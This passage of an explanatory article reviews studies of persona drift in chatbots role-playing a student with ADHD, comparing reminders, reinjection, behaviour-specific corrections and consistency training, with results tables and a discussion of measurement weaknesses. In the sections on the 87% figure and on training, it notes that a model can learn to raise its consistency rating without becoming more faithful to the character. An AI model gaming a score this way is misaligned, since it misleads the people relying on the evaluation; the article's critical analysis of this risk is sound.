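> You gave the pupil the answer in your last two replies. The next time the pupil gets stuck, ask what they have tried so far.

The message was visible to the student model for only one reply, and the friend never saw it. In some conversations, the software sent it after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent it only when the total score was more than about four points away from its level at turn 4.

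| Message | When it was sent | Median change in score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −21.0 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | −15.5 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When the score had drifted | −15.2 | 27% |
| Reinjection | Fixed schedule | −13.2 | 35% |
| Reinjection | When the score had drifted | −12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific correction | When the score had drifted | −6.9 | 87% |

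The last column covers only the period after turn 8, since no message could have had an effect before then. All five interventions slowed the decline significantly, but the score still fell in every condition.

Waiting for drift before intervening gave no clear advantage over the fixed schedule, and the software detected a problem only after the student had drifted. Conversations in which drift triggered the interventions also typically needed more of them, with four reinjections or five reminders compared with three on the schedule.

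Reinjection did better than the short reminder overall, but the difference wasn't significant at either symptom level on its own. With moderate symptoms, the reminder didn't clearly help. A reminder may be enough to restore a vivid character but too vague to restore a subtle one.

The effect of each message also seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, the score barely changed over the four turns after a message and fell by about five points over the next four. The five-point fall includes the early decline, before anyone had intervened. In a separate set of runs, sending five messages instead of three helped only slightly.

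These results don't show why the persona faded. The short reminder slowed the loss even though it contained no information about the student, so the models could still use the original description when prompted to. That is consistent with attention decay, but also with the models having slipped into ordinary friendly conversation and continuing it unless prompted otherwise.

### How far to trust the 87%

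In the main results, the average score fell by 2.39 points every four turns after turn 8 with no intervention, and by 0.32 with behaviour-specific corrections:

Reduction = 1 − 0.32 / 2.39 ≈ 0.87

Over the whole conversation, the improvement was smaller. The median loss was 6.9 points instead of 21.0, or about two thirds less.

The more serious problem is that DeepSeek based its corrections on the same 18 items used to measure success. If the judges' ratings for restlessness drop, its correction is an instruction to fidget. The student then mentions fidgeting and the ratings rise, whether or not the student has become more convincing.

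Another weakness is that the target came from the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, not from a real student. If the model overacted at the start, the corrections would have kept it overacting. No human rated the conversations. The four models that judged them agreed closely with one another, but the same models had played the student, and one had also written the corrections.

Some of the decline may also have been natural, since a real student might describe a chaotic morning and then discuss a group project calmly.

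Still, the 87% is probably at least partly real. The judges never saw the corrections, and each correction applied to only one of the two student replies in the part they rated next. But the method differed from reinjection in several ways at once, adding a second model, recent context and new wording, so Leins and colleagues call this result exploratory.

A better test would use one questionnaire to write the corrections and another to measure success, or have people who know students with ADHD rate the transcripts. It should also include corrections given on a fixed schedule and corrections written without the ratings. If those worked nearly as well, a user could get most of the benefit by noticing what has changed and telling the model.

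### Training a model to stay in character

Developers can also train a model to keep a persona. Leins and colleagues report that Abdulhai and colleagues did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that were rated highly in training. Abdulhai's team rated whole conversations for how consistent the persona was, and reduced inconsistency by over 55%.

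Li and colleagues argue that models drift because their developers mostly trained them on single exchanges rather than long conversations. If they are right, training addresses the cause of the problem. But training on a consistency score carries the same risk as the ADHD corrections, because a model can learn to raise its score without becoming more faithful to the character. Consistency can also be the wrong goal, since some characters should change during a conversation.

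### What each remedy needs

The percentages in these studies can't be used to rank the remedies, because each study measured something different. The remedies' requirements are easier to compare.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | Access to the prompt | Weak for subtle personas |
| Reinjection | Access to the prompt | Uses more tokens, and the effect fades |
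| Behaviour-specific correction | Access to the prompt, and a person or second model to spot what has changed | May improve the rating more than the persona |
| Split-softmax or separate attention | The model's weights and code that changes how it runs | Can lower accuracy or make the output incoherent |
| Activation capping | The model's weights and thousands of sample answers to find the axis | Protects only the default assistant |
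| Training for consistency | The model's weights, training data and computing power | Expensive, and may reward rigid behaviour |

People who use a commercial chatbot can choose only from the methods in the first three rows, but the others may not work much better. Studies by Li and colleagues and by Robinette and colleagues compared repeating the instructions with changing the model's attention, and repetition worked nearly as well overall or better in later rounds.

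Repeating the persona also uses little of the context window. A 200-token persona repeated after every fourth reply adds 5,000 tokens over a hundred replies, or 0.5% of a million-token window. The messages in Leins and colleagues' experiment were temporary, but in an ordinary chat the repeated text stays in the conversation. This might make its effect last longer or start to crowd out other instructions, and their experiment can't show which.
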